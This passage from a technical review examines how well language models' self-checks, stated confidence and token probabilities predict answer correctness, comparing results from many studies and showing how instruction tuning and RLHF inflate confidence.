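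| Hybrid | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Hybrid, "none of the above" | 0.75 | not available | 0.52 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that self-evaluation ranks answers better than likelihood. For PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA, the best score rose from 0.50 with likelihood to 0.75 with self-evaluation. But GPT-3's best score was 0.52, barely better than guessing, and on summaries the best self-evaluation method beat length-normalised likelihood by only 0.02.

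TruthfulQA is also an unusually hard test for likelihood. Popular misconceptions appear often in text, so a model may well give them a high probability, which would help explain why sequence probability did worse than chance. The two methods also did not always score the same answers, because each chose its own from the four samples. With PaLM-2, sequence probability chose a correct answer for 48% of the questions and sample-and-evaluate for 59%.

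Kapikiran and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer models and added two other sets of questions. With GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a single Boolean self-check had an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.48 for sequence probability and 0.53 for length-normalised likelihood. On medical exam questions, length-normalised likelihood did best, with 0.67 against 0.64 for the self-check and 0.63 for sequence probability. It also beat the self-check on the medical questions with Ministral-3-3B, a much smaller model, by 0.70 to 0.65. The advantage that Ren and colleagues found therefore seems to depend heavily on the questions.

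Their result for "none of the above" held up better. Adding the option improved AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons.

### How self-checks fail

A model may affirm whatever answer it is given. Matta and colleagues tested this by sampling 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions and scoring every distinct answer. Only one answer to a question can be right, so the scores should add up to 1. On average, the total was off by 5.1 for written probabilities and by 4.1 for the Boolean self-check. Because a total can be at most 1 too low, errors this large mean that the model endorsed many incompatible answers. One remedy is to divide each score by the total for the competing answers.

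Both methods also ranked answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.56 for written probabilities and 0.60 for the Boolean self-check, against 0.83 for the share of samples that agreed with the answer. These figures come from a single reasoning model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, but *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports similar AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61 for P(True) on questions about tables, across three models. With Gemini, the AUROC was 0.507 for P(True) and 0.812 for stated confidence, so stated confidence carried useful information about Gemini's errors that P(True) missed.

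A model may also give one option letter a higher probability regardless of which answer it labels. If a bias towards A triples the ratio of p(A) to p(B), a score that should be 0.5 becomes 0.75. A constant bias like this harms calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged. Swapping the options and averaging the two scores reduces the bias. For sample-and-select, Ren and colleagues averaged over every order of the four answers. On TruthfulQA this raised PaLM-2's accuracy from 58.3% to 58.9% and lowered its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.52, so they decided it wasn't worth the extra computation.

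Small changes in wording can also shift the scores. Meyer and colleagues tried two other prompts on the same fixed answers. In one, they asked for the probability of being right on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other, they asked for the probability of being wrong and subtracted it from 1. The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of the 99 answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8.

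Phalod found a case where the wording of the self-check prompt determined whether it outperformed sequence probability. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answering multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, length-normalised likelihood had an AUROC of 0.611. A prompt that asked the model to audit the answer got 0.620, but one that asked whether the answer was correct got 0.548. Anyone who tests only one prompt could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about self-checks in general.

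### The language of the question, answer and check

The check may be in a different language from the question or the answer, as when a company uses one English prompt to check replies to customers in India. Yeom and colleagues varied the languages of the question, answer and check separately, using English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. They tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of 960 questions. Each model answered every question in all 36 combinations of question language and requested answer language, then checked each answer in all six languages. This produced about a million answers and 6.2 million checks.

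Changing the language of the check instructions shifted average ECE by up to 0.04 and AUROC by up to 0.02. It can't affect accuracy, because the answers stay the same. French instructions gave the lowest ECE on all three sets, and Korean or Chinese instructions gave the highest. Individual scores could change far more. One correct French answer scored 1.00 with English or French instructions, but less than 0.001 with Chinese or Hindi ones.

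The language of the answer mainly affected how well the confidence scores ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. On trivia and on questions about particular cultures, AUROC rose by about 0.02 to 0.03 when the requested answer language matched that of the question or the check, but calibration didn't improve. On MMMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, AUROC rose by at most 0.006.

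The language of the question had its largest effect on accuracy. On MMMLU, accuracy was 20 percentage points higher in English than in Hindi, though translation errors probably explain part of the gap. A confidence score that is well calibrated in English could therefore be much too high in Hindi unless it falls with accuracy.

These effects are small compared with the overall calibration error. The average ECE was between 0.27 and 0.37, so even the best language for the check would leave the scores badly calibrated. But a cut-off chosen with English instructions may not work with a translated prompt.

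### How many extra calls each method needs

The table counts model calls beyond the one that produces the first answer. The counts are based on five distinct answers for Kadavath's comparison method and four for Ren and colleagues' methods.

| Method | Extra answers | Checks | Total extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-stage stated confidence, with one or several guesses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
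| Boolean or probability self-check | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Boolean self-check with both option orders | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Boolean self-check estimated from ten replies | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Boolean self-check with comparison samples | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Sample-and-select | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Sample-and-evaluate | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Adding "none of the above" needs no extra model call because it is another option in the selection prompt. Ren and colleagues put the added inference time at one or two times the original, but this seems to leave out the time spent sampling several answers.

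For long answers, a single Boolean self-check may take much less compute than sampling even one more answer. The self-check has to process the question and answer again but needs only one new token, while another sampled answer could run to hundreds. Smith and Ferrie point out that caching can reduce the compute for a self-check further, because the model doesn't have to process the original query a second time.

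## What Tian et al. found for short answers and RLHF models

Tian and colleagues compared sampled label probability, self-checks and one-stage stated confidence on the same questions. Asking a model for its confidence improved calibration when the model stated it together with the answer, and usually improved it more when the model had to offer several guesses. Asking afterwards whether a single answer was right, as a self-check does, brought little or no improvement. Later papers often cite the study as showing that asking a model for its confidence works better than reading token probabilities, which is broader than these results support.

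### Five models and three sets of questions

The models were GPT-3.5 (the gpt-3.5-turbo version available in June 2023), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. Only the Llama model has open weights. The questions were all 817 from TruthfulQA, 1,000 from TriviaQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a crowdsourced set of science exam questions. The prompts asked for the shortest possible guess, not a full sentence.

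A correct answer may be worded differently from the reference answer, so Tian and colleagues had a GPT model judge whether the two meant the same thing. They used GPT-3.5 for SciQ and TruthfulQA, and GPT-4 for TriviaQA because GPT-3.5 had often disagreed with a human grader on that dataset.

Grading errors matter because a confident right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues used automatic matching to grade answers to 100 trivia questions, then checked by hand every answer it had marked wrong. Four of DeepSeek Flash's 14 and three of Claude Sonnet 5's 12 were actually right. The matching only compared text, so a GPT grader may well make fewer mistakes.

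Many providers did not offer token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated label probability by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the share that gave the most common answer. This estimate tends to be too high when the model is unsure, because chance helps determine which answer is most common. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common one will make up 62% of ten samples on average, not 50%. But this bias probably doesn't explain much of the result. With 20 samples the average would fall to 59%, and Tian and colleagues found that using 20 did not meaningfully improve GPT-3.5's calibration.

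The study defines ECE with squared gaps, but its figures look like ordinary, unsquared ones. If a model calls nearly every answer true, so that its confidence is always close to 1, the Brier score and the unsquared ECE will both be close to the error rate. The squared ECE will be close to the square of the error rate. On TruthfulQA, the Boolean self-check had a Brier score of 0.476 and an ECE of 0.471 after temperature scaling. Squared gaps would have given an ECE of about 0.23. An ECE of 0.14 in this study therefore probably means an average gap of 14 percentage points, not 37.

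### Which ways of asking worked

The table gives ECE for GPT-3.5, before any rescaling.

| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled label probability | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Boolean self-check | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Two-stage, one guess (probability self-check) | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Two-stage, one guess after written reasoning | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Two-stage, two guesses | 0.047 | 0.169 | 0.395 |
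| Two-stage, four guesses | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |
| One-stage, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One-stage, two guesses | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| One-stage, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| One-stage, confidence in words | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |

The Boolean self-check was worse than sampled label probability on all three sets. Part of the gap may arise because the self-check was applied to a single sampled answer, while the label probability was for the most common of ten, which is more likely to be right. Tian and colleagues also estimated the self-check score by sampling replies, so a model with a 90% chance of replying "true" would often get a score of exactly 1.

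The probability self-check was slightly better than sampled label probability on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, but much worse on SciQ. Having the model explain its reasoning before it answered made little difference.

One-stage confidence beat sampled label probability on every dataset, even with one guess. But the abstract's claim that stated confidence often cut ECE by about half depends heavily on the extra guesses. Going from one guess to four raised the reduction from 51% to 61% on TriviaQA, from 9% to 75% on SciQ and from 14% to 55% on TruthfulQA.

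Extra guesses also improved the two-stage method, which gave mixed results with one guess but beat sampled label probability on all three datasets with two or four. A model that has just listed "Sydney" and "Melbourne" as alternatives should be less likely to give "Canberra" a probability of 1. Extra guesses seem to help mainly by lowering inflated scores. Going from one guess to four in the one-stage prompt raised GPT-3.5's selective AUC, the area under the curve of selective accuracy against coverage, by only about 0.02 on TriviaQA and SciQ, and lowered it by 0.09 on TruthfulQA.

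In the verbal version, the model expressed its confidence by choosing from a list of phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely". Tian and colleagues converted each phrase to a number using a survey of 123 people. They also tried replacing the survey's numbers with the actual accuracy of the answers the model had labelled with each phrase. This lowered ECE to 0.058, 0.064 and 0.125, but it requires answers already marked right or wrong, so it is fairer to compare these results with rescaled scores.

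The evidence about self-checks is more limited than it may appear from the table. Tian and colleagues report the Boolean and two-stage results only for GPT-3.5. For the other four models, they compare sampled label probability only with one-stage confidence.

### After temperature scaling

Marked answers can be used to correct a bad scale, so it matters how much of the advantage remains after rescaling. Tian and colleagues fitted a temperature on one fifth of the questions, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for each fifth. These are the results for GPT-3.5.

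| Method | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, SciQ | ECE, TruthfulQA | Brier, TriviaQA | Brier, SciQ | Brier, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled label probability | 0.097 | 0.180 | 0.317 | 0.142 | 0.223 | 0.345 |
| One-stage, one guess | 0.076 | 0.084 | 0.256 | 0.138 | 0.214 | 0.322 |
| One-stage, two guesses | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.115 | 0.139 | 0.201 | 0.252 |
| One-stage, four guesses | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.189 | 0.144 | 0.209 | 0.284 |

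The calibration advantage remained, but the Brier scores, which also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, were much closer. The four methods were nearly tied on TriviaQA, and the gap was small on SciQ and large only on TruthfulQA. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, sampled label probability had the best Brier score, 0.077 against 0.081 to 0.084 for the stated probabilities. For someone with a few hundred marked trivia questions, asking the model for a probability would therefore have had little advantage in accuracy, though asking once takes much less compute than sampling ten answers.

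The rescaled comparison may also be slightly unfair to token probabilities. If all ten samples agree, the score is exactly 1, which temperature scaling can't change. An exact sequence probability would almost always be a little below 1, so scaling could lower it. But the same problem affects stated confidence whenever a model writes "1.0".

### Ranking, and two weaker models

The table shows selective AUC for sampled label probability and for one-stage confidence with one guess. Higher is better.

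| Model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.869 | 0.879 | 0.752 | 0.744 | 0.418 | 0.545 |
| GPT-4 | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.820 | 0.843 | 0.462 | 0.622 |
| Claude 1 | 0.915 | 0.839 | 0.786 | 0.663 | 0.418 | 0.411 |
| Claude 2 | 0.882 | 0.903 | 0.762 | 0.776 | 0.319 | 0.573 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.865 | 0.793 | 0.707 | 0.648 | 0.407 | 0.502 |

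Stated confidence had the larger area under the curve for only two of the five models on TriviaQA and two on SciQ, but for four on TruthfulQA. This area also depends on accuracy, and the two methods could choose different answers, so small differences mean little. Still, stated confidence had no general advantage on this measure outside TruthfulQA.

TruthfulQA is a special case because a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in all ten samples. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stated their confidence in words, they used less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other two sets. Perhaps they detected something in the questions that made a mistake likely, which agreement between samples could not show.

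Claude 1 is the clearest exception to the main finding. When it was asked for one guess, its stated confidence had a higher ECE than sampled label probability on SciQ (0.265 against 0.216) and TruthfulQA (0.440 against 0.432). Asking for four guesses lowered the ECE on both, but on TriviaQA the two methods were about level (0.075 against 0.074). Stated confidence was also worse than label probability for ranking Claude 1's answers on all three datasets.

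The default sampling settings may have affected the sampled scores for both Claude models. They restricted each choice to the most likely tokens, which together made up 70% of the probability. This removes many unlikely answers, so the samples agree more often than the model's full probabilities would imply. These scores are therefore further from a true sequence probability than those for the GPT models.

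For Llama-2-70B-Chat, the confidence stated with a single guess had a lower ECE than sampled label probability on all three datasets, with 0.071 against 0.151 on TriviaQA. But its Brier score on TriviaQA was worse even after scaling, at 0.186 against 0.156, and it ranked answers less well on both TriviaQA and SciQ. The stated confidences were closer to the model's average accuracy but less useful for identifying wrong answers.

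### How later papers describe the result

Later papers often drop these distinctions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites Tian and colleagues for the claim that asking an instruction-tuned model for its confidence gives better calibration than "logit-based methods", although the 2023 study used samples rather than logits for its comparison.

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) clearly defines "verbalized confidence" to include both stated numbers and P(True), the Boolean self-check. But a reader who applied that definition to Tian et al.'s 2023 result would wrongly conclude that the self-check beat sampled label probability, when it did worse on all three datasets.

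*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Tian and colleagues, together with another study, for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF push stated confidence further towards certainty. But Tian and colleagues compared the calibration of Llama-2-70B's token probabilities, not its stated confidence, before and after RLHF, and found that it generally got worse. They presented stated confidence as a way to recover some of the lost calibration.

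*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) cites the 2023 finding but adds that other empirical work generally favours token-based methods.

### What the study left open

Tian and colleagues did not test small models. The only model they tested with a published size was Llama-2-70B-Chat, which is nearly nine times as large as the 8B models in many later comparisons. Asking a model for its confidence worked least well with Llama-2-70B-Chat and one other model, so the results give no reason to expect that a much smaller model would do better.

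Tian et al. also left out long answers, reasoning and arithmetic, and they name these gaps as limitations. Short answers are the easiest case for a stated probability because it only has to cover one fact. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) tested long-form scientific questions and found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in instruction-tuned models, which gave high scores whether or not they were right.

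The main comparison also uses sampling instead of exact token probabilities. Sampling should usually be a stronger baseline than the probability of one wording, but with only ten samples, many answers tie at a confidence of 1, which makes them harder to rank. The study therefore doesn't show whether stated confidence is better than an exact sequence probability.

### Contrary results from 2023 and 2024

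Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tested models' stated confidence on arithmetic, commonsense, law and other reasoning tasks. The models mostly gave scores between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Even GPT-4 had an average ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of only 0.63.

Xiong and colleagues also compared stated confidence with exact sequence probability, using GPT-3 on five tasks. With a prompt that asked for several guesses, following Tian and colleagues, average AUROC was 0.54 for stated confidence and 0.60 for sequence probability. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the averages were 0.50 and 0.55. They concluded that token-based methods were better, but only by a narrow margin.

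Their ECE figures for sequence probability need careful interpretation. With the reasoning prompt, GPT-3 answered 52.31% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems correctly, and sequence probability had an ECE of 52.30%. The two numbers match because multiplying the probabilities of so many tokens gave almost every answer a score near zero. With the several-guess prompt, GPT-3 answered only 11.5% of the same problems correctly, so scores near zero looked well calibrated, with an ECE of 7.7% compared with 77.4% for stated confidence.

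A separate test on GPT-3.5 is closer to the original comparison because it compares a prompt asking for several guesses with agreement among five samples. Stated confidence had a slightly lower average ECE (0.178 versus 0.187) but also a lower average AUROC (0.65 versus 0.73). Most of the AUROC difference came from GSM8K, where the sampled answers included written reasoning and the answers with stated confidence did not. Without GSM8K, the average AUROCs are nearly equal (0.67 for stated confidence and 0.68 for agreement), and stated confidence is better calibrated (ECE of 0.173 versus 0.218). These results contradict the original comparison much less than the paper's general conclusions might suggest.

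Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) disagreed more strongly in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* They asked four models short factual questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and told them to add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. They also averaged the logprobs of each answer's tokens and counted the model as confident if this average was above a cut-off, which they tuned on a fifth of the questions. They then measured how often each kind of confidence matched whether the answer was right.

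The table adds a simple baseline, the score a method would get by calling every answer uncertain. It equals the model's error rate.

| Model | Stated | Token probability | Always "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45.1% | 72.5% | 70.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 62.6% | 71.9% | 70.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 51.8% | 65.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.5% | 67.4% | 57.7% |

Token probability did better than stated confidence for all four models, but for the two 7B models it beat the baseline by only about two percentage points. Most of its advantage for those two models came from a tuned cut-off, which stated confidence didn't have and which reflected that the models were usually wrong.

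Ni and colleagues also calculated rank correlations with correctness, which need no cut-off. Token probability did better in six of eight combinations of model and question set. The exceptions were Mistral on Natural Questions and GPT-3.5 Instruct on questions about the children of famous people's parents. These correlations are better evidence for token probability than the matching rates, although stated confidence with only two values can't rank answers finely. They don't directly contradict Tian and colleagues, who asked models for numerical probabilities and mainly found that these were better calibrated.

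### Tests on newer models

*Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to filling the gap left by sampling, because it compares stated probabilities with exact sequence probabilities for 12 open-weight models. These are the ECE figures for the five largest models on Natural Questions, using the same prompt for both scores.

| Model | Sequence probability | Stated | Sequence probability, scaled | Stated, scaled |
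|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.445 | 0.512 | 0.249 | 0.187 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.445 | 0.406 | 0.302 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.301 | 0.435 | 0.231 | 0.122 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.470 | 0.433 | 0.321 | 0.065 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.513 | 0.472 | 0.269 | 0.167 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than sequence probability for three of the five models before temperature scaling and for all five afterwards. Sequence probability had the higher selective AUC for three models. The calibration result partly held, but both scores were far too high before scaling.

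Xia and colleagues report that stated confidence won the fewest comparisons of any method. But that count covers four prompt styles, only one of which asked for a confidence, and the competitors included models trained specifically to predict correctness. The count is therefore a poor guide to whether stated confidence beats sequence probability.

Tao and colleagues found less support for asking models to state their confidence. They compared stated confidence with semantic uncertainty, which is based on repeated samples and so resembles the method that did worse in Tian et al.'s 2023 study. Semantic uncertainty had the lower ECE in 13 of 14 combinations of model and question set. For GPT-5-mini on PopQA, it was 0.11, against 0.33 for stated confidence. The exception was GPT-5-nano on SimpleQA, where stated confidence did slightly better. But they tested only one kind of stated confidence,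 so the results don't show whether asking for several guesses would have closed the gap.

Stated confidence had a lower ECE than perplexity for gpt-oss-120b and a higher ECE for Qwen3-235B on all three question sets. Perplexity ranked answers better in five of the six combinations of model and question set.

The clearest but smallest replication of the original finding comes from Meyer and colleagues, who used 99 trivia questions to compare one-stage stated confidence with the share of three extra samples that agreed with the answer. Agreement had an ECE of 0.064 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.144 for Claude Sonnet 5, more than double the figures for stated confidence. It also ranked answers less well, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, while stated confidence exceeded 0.93 for both models. Three samples allow only four possible scores, which limits ranking, but more samples would not have fixed every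 error. All three extra samples repeated the wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.

The language of the questions can also change the result. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice test in English and African languages. Stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated in English, but in the African languages stated confidence was worse, with an ECE of 0.561 against 0.429 for token probability. Stated confidence also ranked answers less well than token probability in both English and the African languages.

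Kim and Kang reused the one-guess prompt from Tian et al. (2023) on five open-weight models. They kept the question, the answer and the stated confidence fixed, but varied the text that came before the answer when they read its token probabilities. That text often determined whether the stated confidence or the token probabilities gave the better score.

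## How instruction tuning changes both kinds of confidence

Post-training usually makes a model's token probabilities too high. It also inflates the confidence the model reports when asked. In a 2026 test of six open-weight models, self-checks were usually worse calibrated than token probabilities after tuning, but this was no longer true when the researchers changed who appeared to have given the answer.

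### Why rewards push probabilities towards 1

Suppose a model faces a hundred obscure questions, each with two candidate answers, and the likelier candidate is right in 70 of them. Let q be the probability the model gives to the likelier candidate. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct continuation, so the average loss is

Loss = −0.7 × log q − 0.3 × log(1 − q)

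This is lowest at q = 0.7, the calibrated value. Now suppose training instead pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Average reward = 0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q)

This is highest at q = 1. A model that always picks the likelier candidate earns 0.7, while one that picks it 70% of the time earns 0.58.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) applies this reasoning to the main training methods. Supervised fine-tuning on example replies uses the same loss as pretraining, so it teaches a model to match the frequencies in its data. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, raise the probability of replies that earn above-average rewards, and repeated updates can turn a slight advantage into near certainty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to widen the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies. Its loss keeps falling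 as the gap grows, so it sets no limit on how wide the gap should be.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits the effect but may not prevent it. In the example, with a penalty weight of 0.1, the best odds are the starting odds of 7 to 3 multiplied by e^(0.4/0.1), or about 127 to 1, so q is about 0.99.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that rewarding right answers also encourages guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know".

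*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining should produce calibration even for whole answers. If a model gives its answers a confidence of 70% but only 60% are right, it could lower its loss by making those answers less likely. Pretraining should remove such errors whenever the correction is easy to learn, which requires the model to be able to predict its likely answers before it starts writing. The argument doesn't cover RLHF or DPO, but it doesn't rule out good calibration after them.

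### Early evidence, and a temperature of 2.5

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 was the first to show that preference training harmed calibration, according to *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025). Tian and colleagues generally found the same for Llama-2-70B.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. With two options, that temperature lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86 and one of 0.9 to 0.71.

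The same temperature worked on all three, so RLHF had apparently sharpened the probabilities fairly uniformly, without destroying the information in them. But this was a quick experiment on one kind of RLHF model, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature couldn't correct.

### Six models before and after tuning

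A chat model has different parameters from its base model, and its input has a chat template, formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated these two differences by testing each model as a base version, a tuned version without the template and a tuned version with it.

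The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. Confidence was the probability the model assigned to the option's letter. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
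| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Instruction tuning raised ECE in every model, by 0.131 on average, and the template added another 0.027. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 percentage points with tuning and another 1.1 with the template, but confidence rose more. The template mattered most for Llama 3.1 8B, where it accounted for about half of the increase.

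These results are much more consistent than those of Ganesh and colleagues, who tested older or smaller models on intent classification and found that tuning worsened calibration in some and improved it in others. The effect of tuning therefore seems to depend on the task and on how the developer trained the model.

### Self-checks on the same models

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the same models about each of the four options in turn, using a Boolean self-check in one version and asking for a percentage in another. Here are the ECEs for the tuned models with the chat template, when the option appeared as the model's own answer.

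| Model | Option letter | Boolean self-check | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.167 | 0.233 | 0.513 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.242 | 0.214 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.137 | 0.194 | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.421 | 0.655 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.245 | 0.318 | 0.677 |

The Boolean self-check had a higher ECE than the option letter in five of the six models, although the two were nearly equal for Llama 3.1 70B. Stated percentages were far worse in all six. This looks like the opposite of what Tian and colleagues found for confidence stated together with a short answer.

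However, the comparison is unfair to self-checks. The probabilities of the four letters must sum to 1, so a high score for one option means low scores for the others. Self-checks rate each option separately, so a model can affirm all four. Averaged over the models, the total confidence in the four options was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the models were asked.

The two sets of scores also seem to cover different answers. The paper describes scoring all four options in both experiments, but the option-letter results appear to cover only the option the model chose. A model that is always certain of its choice has an ECE and Brier score about equal to its error rate if only the chosen option is scored, but half that if all four are. Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 41.9% of the questions, and its ECE and Brier score were 0.421 and 0.416.

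In the self-check experiment, three of every four answers were wrong by design. A model that affirmed every option would have an ECE of 0.75, but only 0.419 if it were tested on just the options that Gemma 3 4B chose. The results are therefore stronger evidence that tuned models readily affirm wrong options than that the option letter is a better score for a model's chosen answer.

Self-checks became less well calibrated with tuning. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.096 for the base models to 0.288 for the tuned models with the template. This comparison is fairer because the method stays the same. Stated percentages were already poorly calibrated before tuning, and their average ECE rose from 0.393 to 0.608.

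Some of the good base-model results are less impressive than they look. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of just 0.021 on the Boolean self-check, but its Brier score was 0.188. Giving every option a confidence of 0.25 would have produced an ECE of 0 and almost the same Brier score, so the self-check contained very little information about which option was right. Llama 3.1 70B lost more useful information through instruction tuning, which raised its Brier score from 0.099 to 0.183.

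### Ownership bias

The self-check scores are high partly because tuned models assign more confidence to an answer that appears to be their own, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call ownership bias. To test for it, they changed only where the answer appeared in the prompt. It was either in the assistant's message, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's message with the question.

On MMLU, the average Boolean self-check score was 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to come from the assistant. The gap was 18.1 points for stated percentages and 26.8 points for confidence expressed in words, from "very low" to "very high". It varied widely between models; for the Boolean self-check, it was 7 points with Qwen3 30B and 31 with Gemma 3 4B.

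The researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn, including options the model would have rejected. So the bias depends on which speaker the answer is attributed to, not on whether the model wrote it.

Kadavath and colleagues had earlier observed that base models were worse at judging their own samples than answers written by people. They suggested that a model's own mistakes may be close to what it would rate as correct, which makes them harder to judge. That explanation can't account for this result, where the model judges two identical answers differently.

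This result is also unexpected given sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, which should raise confidence in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models treat an answer's presence in the assistant's message as a sign that it is probably right. But the prompts for stated confidence also changed from asking about "your answer" to "the answer", so the wording may explain part of the effect.

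The remedy is to put the model's answer in the user's message before running the self-check, which needs no training or extra calls. The Boolean self-check then had a lower ECE than the option letter in five of the six models. The exception was Qwen3 30B, where the self-check's ECE was 0.149 and the option letter's was 0.137. For Llama 3.1 70B, the self-check's ECE fell from 0.113 to 0.022. Stated percentages also improved, but their average ECE was still 0.429.

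Lowering confidence is bound to help when three quarters of the answers are wrong, so the results on open questions, where the model judges one answer at a time, are more informative. These are the average reductions in the Boolean self-check's ECE.

| Question set | Reduction in ECE |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.142 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.071 |
| MMLU without the options | 0.063 |

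On GSM8K, Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B showed little or no benefit, with a change of at most 0.011. GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, showed the same bias on multiple-choice MMLU, with a gap of 7.6 points for the Boolean self-check and 22.2 points for confidence stated in words.

The study doesn't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether changing the speaker helps a self-check rank correct answers above wrong ones or only lowers its scores. Rescaling could also lower the scores, but it requires answers already marked right or wrong, so changing the speaker is most useful when there are none.

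### Confident errors at each stage of training

Multiple-choice questions don't show what happens when a model writes its own answer. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 22,267 short factual questions, scored the answers by length-normalised likelihood, and counted an answer as confident if it scored at least 0.95.

They followed Llama 3.1 8B through the stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards the model for correct ones. The final column is derived from the two before it.

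| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Error rate of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors became almost 14 times as common after instruction tuning. Most of that increase is because the tuned model gave about four times as many confident answers. The error rate among those answers also roughly tripled, which is a clear loss of calibration. Answers scored 0.95 or higher should be wrong at most 5% of the time, and only the base model met that standard.

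Supervised fine-tuning raised the error rate too, although it uses the same loss as pretraining. That loss trains the model to match example replies, which may state an answer whether or not the model learned the fact in pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues, who used sampled label probability with 50 samples per question, found less harm at this stage. For a Mistral 7B model, calibration was much worse after DPO but stayed closer to the base model's after supervised fine-tuning.

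Their results also show that sampling doesn't avoid the problem. Across more than 650 experiments, base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, and tuned models were typically overconfident.

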